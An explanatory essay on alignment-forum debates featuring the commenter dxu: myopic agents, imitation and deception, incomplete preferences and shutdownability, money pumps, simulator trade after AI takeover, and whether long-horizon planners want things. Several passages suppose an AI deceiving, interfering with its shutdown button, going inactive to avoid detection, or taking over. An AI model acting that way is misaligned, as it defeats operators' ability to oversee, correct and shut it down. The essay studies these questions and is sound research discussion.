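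Ngo also objected that dxu had misplaced the burden of proof. If a critic has to refute each deep theory in detail, you will also end up believing the ones that link advanced AI to capitalism or to symbolic logic. Someone suggested that such bad theories are easy to recognize because counterexamples come to mind so easily. For instance, an AI that kills everyone doesn't look much like the next stage of capitalism. Ngo answered that a believer would count it as the latest example of capitalism's destructiveness. He was asking what outsiders should believe if they don't have time to absorb Yudkowsky's intuitions, and he didn't object to Yudkowsky trusting those intuitions himself.

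dxu's demand would be fair to somebody who claimed that expected utility theory gives wrong answers about AI. Ngo claimed only that Yudkowsky hadn't established that it applies, and he doesn't need a list of its failures to say that. Once a critic has accepted both the theorem and the premise that capable agents satisfy its conditions, however, dxu is right that the critic has to say where the argument breaks down.

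### Whether a powerful agent can be myopic

dxu's exchange with the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger probably came shortly before these comments, since dxu's Alignment Forum profile lists it just below them. Hubinger, who posts as evhub, had published *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* on 16 November 2021. He hoped to train a *myopic* agent, which optimises only its immediate output or step and ignores later effects. It could still be useful if its task was to imitate something that does plan ahead. His standard example was HCH, an imaginary process in which a person answers questions with the help of copies of themselves, who can consult further copies in turn.

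Hubinger thought that HCH was probably safe but too weak, and that a myopic agent could be given a stronger task, such as finding the hypothesis that scores highest when its prior probability according to HCH is multiplied by how well it predicts the data. dxu's own question was, "What if any sufficiently powerful objective is non-myopic?" They suggested that perhaps only toy objectives are myopic, and asked in what sense an optimiser is still myopic if it can reason its way to solutions that depend on the distant future. They added that they found Yudkowsky's arguments on this point "quite compelling".

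dxu then switched to their model of Yudkowsky, who on this model would compare the proposal to a perpetual motion machine. Extra gears make the impossible step harder to find but don't remove it. If the agent really is myopic, it won't reproduce the part of the process that does the useful work. If it reproduces that part, it is no safer than the process it imitates.

Hubinger replied that a myopic agent can reason about the future as any optimiser does, by deduction, prediction and search. He called it myopic in the sense that it doesn't deceive, "which is the only sense that we actually care about", and asked what would make it start deceiving. dxu asked why a faithful imitation wouldn't deceive you too, if the process it imitated would do so in some circumstances. They argued that an imitation too crude to pick up the deception would probably also miss the ability to plan, because deception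 is one of the strategies that planning produces. A filter that kept the planning and removed the deception would have to distinguish the strategies people want from the ones they don't, and dxu thought building it would be as hard as alignment. At this point they warned that they were extrapolating from their model of Yudkowsky and that the real Yudkowsky might disagree.

Hubinger agreed that imitating a deceptive process would produce deception, so he proposed imitating a safe one. He said the safe and powerful processes, such as HCH, are too inefficient to run, which is why he would imitate them instead. This answered dxu's question about imitation, and the disagreement moved to whether a process can be both powerful and honest. dxu, still speaking for Yudkowsky, doubted that such a process was easy to get, and asked what myopia added if the process was already safe. Steven Byrnes, another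 alignment researcher, answered based on his own model of Hubinger. He said the process is only an ideal that someone still has to train a real system to match, and myopia is meant to keep that training from introducing new dangers.

Yudkowsky made a different but compatible argument in a comment on the same post. Edouard Harris had imagined imitating a trustworthy man called Bob. Yudkowsky replied that nobody would get a faithful enough copy of Bob until long after the world had otherwise ended, and that imperfect copies doing vast amounts of work would kill you. dxu's dilemma applies even to a perfect imitation, whereas Yudkowsky mainly doubted that anyone would have one in time.

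Hubinger accepted this as an objection to plain imitation, but not to his own proposal. He wanted an agent whose objective concerns only its own actions, not the state of the world, so that it would have no reason to acquire more computing power. One remaining worry was that such agents might cooperate without communicating, because each expects the other to reason as it does. He suggested avoiding this with "the right sort of CDT variant", which would ignore such correlations. dxu had criticised Son-of-CDT for ignoring correlations, but here doing so serves as a safety feature. By dxu's earlier argument, a CDT agent that cares about the future and can rewrite itself will stop ignoring the correlations that arise after the rewrite. A strictly myopic agent would have no motive to make this change, since the benefits come later, so this part of Hubinger's plan depends on the agent staying myopic.

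## Where the same ideas return in dxu's later alignment arguments

Hubinger wanted an agent with no motive to look ahead, while the philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed one with no motive to interfere with its own off switch. In late 2023, dxu doubted that Thornley's agent would leave the switch alone. The proposal relies on incomplete preferences, which means that for some pairs of options, the agent neither prefers one to the other nor considers them exactly tied. Suppose you can't decide between a week in Norway and a week in Japan. If the two were tied, adding a free breakfast to the Norway trip would make you prefer it. If you still can't decide, your preferences are incomplete.

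Thornley wants an AI to have a gap like this between any two courses of events in which it shuts down at different times. It would then have no reason to give anything up to hasten or delay the shutdown. It would still have ordinary preferences between courses of events with the same shutdown time, so it could work towards a goal.

### The money pump

Suppose an agent prefers A+ to A but has no preference between B and either of them. If it starts with A+, it may accept a trade for B, and may then trade B for A. It would then hold A, even though it could have kept A+. Philosophers call this a money pump, which is a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave it worse off by its own preferences.

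Johan Gustafsson argues in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) that such cases show that rationality requires complete preferences. Thornley points out in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that these arguments also need assumptions about how the agent chooses, and he thinks a crucial one is probably false.

Wentworth, who made the prediction about bacteria, once defended an agent that never trades an anchovy pizza for a mushroom one, or the reverse. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), written with David Lorell, he reports that Soares persuaded him to change his mind. Their argument treats an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee whose members each have complete preferences. Wentworth and Lorell expect the members to make contracts with each other until the committee acts as though it had a single complete ranking.

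In a small example, the committee has two members, and either can veto a trade. It will get one of two equally likely offers. One gives the first member 10 units of utility and takes 1 from the second, and the other does the reverse. If the members use their vetoes, both get nothing. If they agree beforehand to accept either offer, each expects 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = 4.5. So they have a reason to precommit, and afterwards the committee accepts trades that one member would have vetoed.

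### Petersen's rule and dxu's objection

Sami Petersen replied to Wentworth and Lorell in August 2023 with *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. An agent that follows his rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, compares whole plans. Among the plans it now finds acceptable, it avoids any that is strictly worse than one it could have chosen earlier. In the money pump it may trade A+ for B, but it will then refuse A, because it could have kept A+. The rule never makes the agent choose against a strict preference, and Petersen proved that the agent avoids foreseeable losses, even under uncertainty.

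In the committee example, this rule excludes refusing both offers, since accepting both is better for each member. But the agent may plan to accept both offers, only the first, which gives the members 5 and −0.5, or only the second. It still has no complete ranking of these plans.

Petersen also considered what he called trammelling, in which repeated choices shrink the set of acceptable options until the agent behaves as though its preferences were complete. He argued that this doesn't happen if the agent knows which choices it will face. He compared such an agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank hay against water. Once it sets off towards the hay, you can predict where it will end up, but it could equally well have set off towards the water. Some trammelling is possible if unforeseen options arise, but Petersen proved a limit on it.

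Wentworth replied a couple of months later that this distinction doesn't help with shutdown. If an AI picks at random between a plan in which somebody presses the button and one in which nobody does, and then defends the chosen plan against the operators, it doesn't matter much that it could have picked the other plan.

dxu joined the discussion soon afterwards, probably in October or November 2023. They argued that "collusion" doesn't require a literal committee. A single agent can notice that its incomplete preferences break down into several complete ones, and trade these off against each other to get more resources. Petersen asked for a precommitment that the agent itself would prefer to what it would otherwise have done. dxu answered that the agent couldn't be made better off precisely because it was already behaving like a colluding committee.

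They then gave an example in which an agent must choose between A and B, which it doesn't rank. If it chooses B, it can later keep B or trade it for A+, which it prefers to A but doesn't rank against B. Taking A is worse than taking B and trading it for A+, so an agent that foresees the offer will always take B first. The later offer therefore determines an earlier choice between two options that the agent doesn't rank.

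If B is a state in which somebody has pressed the button, the agent will sometimes act to influence the button. In another comment, dxu imagined an AI that arranges to wake up in better circumstances, then goes inactive to avoid detection. An agent that refuses to pass through the inactive state misses a certain gain, and one that passes through it behaves like the committee.

Petersen replied that his rule allows the agent to end up with either A+ or B, so the agent has no reason to make one more likely at the expense of the other. dxu pointed out that the first move was still compulsory. dxu also considered letting the agent's starting point break ties, so that an agent starting with A would aim for A+ and one starting with B would keep B. But then an AI that starts with the button unpressed will aim for the best unpressed outcome it can foresee, and may stop people from pressing the button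 along the way.

Each of them is right about a different part of the example. The offer of A+ forces the first move but not the final outcome. In Thornley's proposal the options are complete courses of events, including the time of shutdown, so Petersen can say the gap between them remains. But operators also need to know what the AI will do before it reaches that outcome. Petersen acknowledged that he had not yet worked out how his rule would combine with Thornley's other conditions, which are supposed to rule out resistance. dxu's example shows only that incomplete preferences don't rule out resistance by themselves.

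dxu expected a far-sighted agent that passed up such gains to "notice itself failing to exploit them, and self-modify to stop doing that". This resembles their argument about Son-of-CDT, since in both cases an agent rewrites itself to get more of what it already wants. dxu doesn't mention the earlier argument, so the link is an inference. The outcomes differ because the CDT agent can't see any gain in fixing its response to past predictions, whereas the gains in Petersen's examples all lie in the agent's future.

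### A question about investing

Thornley's conditions include the Timestep Dominance Principle. One option timestep-dominates another if it gives at least as much expected utility whichever step the shutdown comes at, and more for at least one step. The agent must then strictly prefer it. An example with invented numbers shows how this would work:

| Option | Utility if shutdown comes at step 1 | Utility if shutdown comes at step 2 |
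|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 10 | 15 |
| Pay to block the button | 9 | 14 |
| Invest | 8 | 25 |

Blocking the button makes a later shutdown more likely, and a later shutdown gives the agent more utility. An ordinary utility maximiser might therefore give something up to block the button. But for each possible shutdown time, carrying on without blocking it is better, so Thornley's agent won't.

dxu asked Thornley, probably in November 2023, whether the principle also forbids giving up some utility now for more later, even when the trade has nothing to do with the button. If the agent were shut down after giving up the utility but before gaining more, it would have done worse by making the trade.

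Thornley corrected this. In the table, investing is worse than carrying on if shutdown comes at step 1 and better if it comes at step 2. Neither option dominates the other, so the principle doesn't apply and the agent may have any preference between them. But Thornley agreed that dxu had asked a good question, because a useful agent should often *prefer* to invest. He would need further principles to ensure this without causing problems elsewhere, and he was still working them out. In these exchanges, dxu looked for the particular step at which a theory fails, as they had asked Ngo to do.

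Thornley and several colleagues have since trained simple agents of this kind. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024), they reduced an agent's reward when it kept choosing runs of the same length. The agents learned to navigate grid worlds effectively while choosing randomly between shorter and longer runs. This result shows that training can produce the intended pattern of choice, but it doesn't test dxu's worry about agents that can foresee a long series of trades and rewrite themselves. Thornley's theoretical paper *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025) derives conditions under which an agent would ignore how likely each run length is.

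### Whether updatelessness makes expected utility unnecessary

Petersen notes that alignment researchers often use "updatelessness" for an informal version of resolute choice, which means making a plan and sticking to it. dxu discussed this idea with the alignment researcher Jeremy Gillen after September 2024. Gillen had suggested that updatelessness removes most of the justification for the conditions in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, because an agent that commits to a whole plan can avoid money pumps without satisfying them. dxu replied that such an agent "recovers most of the behavior" the theorem describes, and asked for a case in which an agent avoids a pump this way, keeps its preferences, and still can't be described as though it had changed them.

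If an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and pays $1 for each trade it likes, it will trade A for C, C for B and B for A, and end up with A again and $3 less. An agent that plans ahead won't complete the cycle. It might trade A for C and then stop, although it prefers B to C. Gillen admitted that it was unclear how the agent would decide where to stop. He agreed with dxu that once it had chosen a plan, somebody could describe it as an expected utility maximiser.

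This description fits a single series of trades. If you offered the same agent a choice between B and C the next day, it would take B, and no single ranking of the three options explains both decisions. But an updateless agent could treat its whole life as one plan that covers the next day's choice too. dxu's point becomes stronger as the agent plans more of its life together.

Gillen thought that one of the theorem's conditions, independence, might be an exception. Independence requires that your preference between two prospects stays the same if you mix each of them with the same chance of a third. Imagine a parent who has one sweet and two children, and prefers tossing a coin to giving the sweet to either child outright. After the toss, a parent who forgot it would want to toss again, and might pay a penny each time. An updateless parent remembers that the other child had a fair chance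 and hands over the sweet. But no expected utility maximiser would pay for the first toss, since a mixture of two outcomes can't be worth more than the better of them. The example seems to meet dxu's challenge, unless one counts the fairness of the toss as part of the outcome.

dxu had pressed Petersen in much the same way, asking whether an agent that avoids losses really differs in its behaviour from one with complete preferences. They don't cite that exchange in replying to Gillen, and their claim about "most of the behavior" is weaker than a claim that expected utility theory follows from avoiding losses.

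### Trade with distant simulators

Some people hope that an AI that takes over will spare humans because of a deal with powerful agents elsewhere. In other branches of the quantum multiverse, humans may have built an AI that shares their values. Those humans could simulate AIs that had taken over, and reward the ones that left their humans a planet. An AI that might be in such a simulation would have a reason to spare the humans around it. Soares and David Matolcsi disagreed about how much such a deal could help humans. dxu's two comments on the dispute, also from after September 2024, concern whether an AI would think it was being simulated.

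The simulators don't know exactly which AIs arise in other branches. If they are uncertain by N bits, they can devote only about 2^−N of their effort to any particular AI, which seems to make it very unlikely that this AI is in a simulation. Matolcsi answered that the AI is equally uncertain about which worlds arise naturally, so it should also multiply the probability that its own world is real by 2^−N. The two factors cancel, and the AI is more likely to be in a simulation than in the real world if the simulators devote enough planets to running simulations.

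dxu thought this was wrong for a Solomonoff inductor, an idealised reasoner that considers every program that could have produced its observations and gives shorter programs more weight. A program for the real world has to model the multiverse and pick out a branch. A program for the simulation has to do this too, and then find a particular simulation inside the branch. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so 20 extra bits would reduce it about a millionfold. dxu added that the simulators live later, when there are many more branches to choose from, and that few of those branches contain anyone running the right simulation.

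Matolcsi replied that a program for the real world also has to find the AI, by specifying Earth and then a time and place. He saw no reason why specifying a distant planet with a server on it should take longer. His reply weakens the claim that finding the simulation is an extra step, but it doesn't answer dxu's point about later branches.

Soares wrote that he "basically" endorsed dxu's argument, so here he was drawing on dxu more than the reverse. In a later reply to dxu, he agreed that simulators can buy much less if they can't fool a superintelligence about where it is. But he thought this hardly mattered, because somebody could still fool aliens in the same branch, or the AI might sell humans to aliens. dxu acknowledged that their argument relied on an idealised reasoner that can tell a very good simulation from a perfect one.

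The link to dxu's comments on Newcomb's problem is weak. Even a CDT agent would spare the humans if it thought it was likely enough to be in a simulation, because its choice there would cause the reward.

### Whether a good planner wants anything

In late November 2023, Soares published *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*. He used "wanting" an outcome to mean bringing it about despite a wide variety of obstacles, whatever goes on inside the system. He argued that an AI that succeeds at long, difficult projects will want things in this sense, though perhaps not the things its makers trained it to pursue.

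The alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that an AI could be good at saying which action would maximise X without wanting X, and might answer just as readily if asked how to maximise Y. dxu replied mainly by quoting an earlier comment by Soares, which they found "reasonably persuasive". Soares argued that the world is too complicated for anyone to write out a full plan in advance. A scientist can't decide today how to respond to every result of every future experiment, so a useful plan has to include a reasoner that interprets the results as they come in. If an AI's advice is to run such a reasoner, or to keep asking the AI what to do next, people still have to align whatever does the reasoning.

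Ryan Greenblatt, another alignment researcher, answered that one can simply ask again at every step. He imagined an AI working on a six-month project while a person rates each hour of its actions by how well they seem to serve the objective. Such an AI might want only to take actions the person will rate highly. Greenblatt thought it would probably perform worse than an AI trained on the final result, but that it was unclear how much worse. He pointed out that corporations also achieve long-term goals without every component wanting them.

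Soares's argument shows that something has to keep reasoning throughout the project, and Greenblatt's example shows that this reasoner needn't care how the project ends. The disagreement resembles the one dxu had with Hubinger about myopic agents two years earlier, though dxu doesn't mention Hubinger in this thread. In both cases, somebody proposed an AI with a narrower objective, and dxu doubted that it could do the planning without the motives that usually come with it.

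Christiano also asked what task an AI would be unable to do before it wanted things. dxu again borrowed from Soares, who had suggested training a model only on data up to 1990 and asking it what superintelligent machines should do. The test was whether it would come up with the indirect answers that alignment researchers later found, such as having the machine work out what people would want on reflection. dxu generalized this to removing all discussion of some deep insight from the training data and seeing whether the model can rediscover it. In 2021 dxu hadn't been much persuaded by questions about advance predictions, but here dxu offered a test that could count against their own view, since a model that passed it without wanting anything would be a counterexample.

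Greenblatt thought that language-model agents might stay controllable as long as most of their ability came from imitating people and from scaffolding that engineers understood. He accepted that this could change if most of their ability came from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. After OpenAI released o1, dxu argued that developers had begun this shift, which "basically obviates" safety arguments based on imitation. Mark Xu called this too strong, because a model that first learns human ways of thinking and then gets rewards for accuracy may be very different from one trained on rewards alone. Another commenter, Bogdan Ionut Cirstea, said it depends on how much the later training changes the model's internals.
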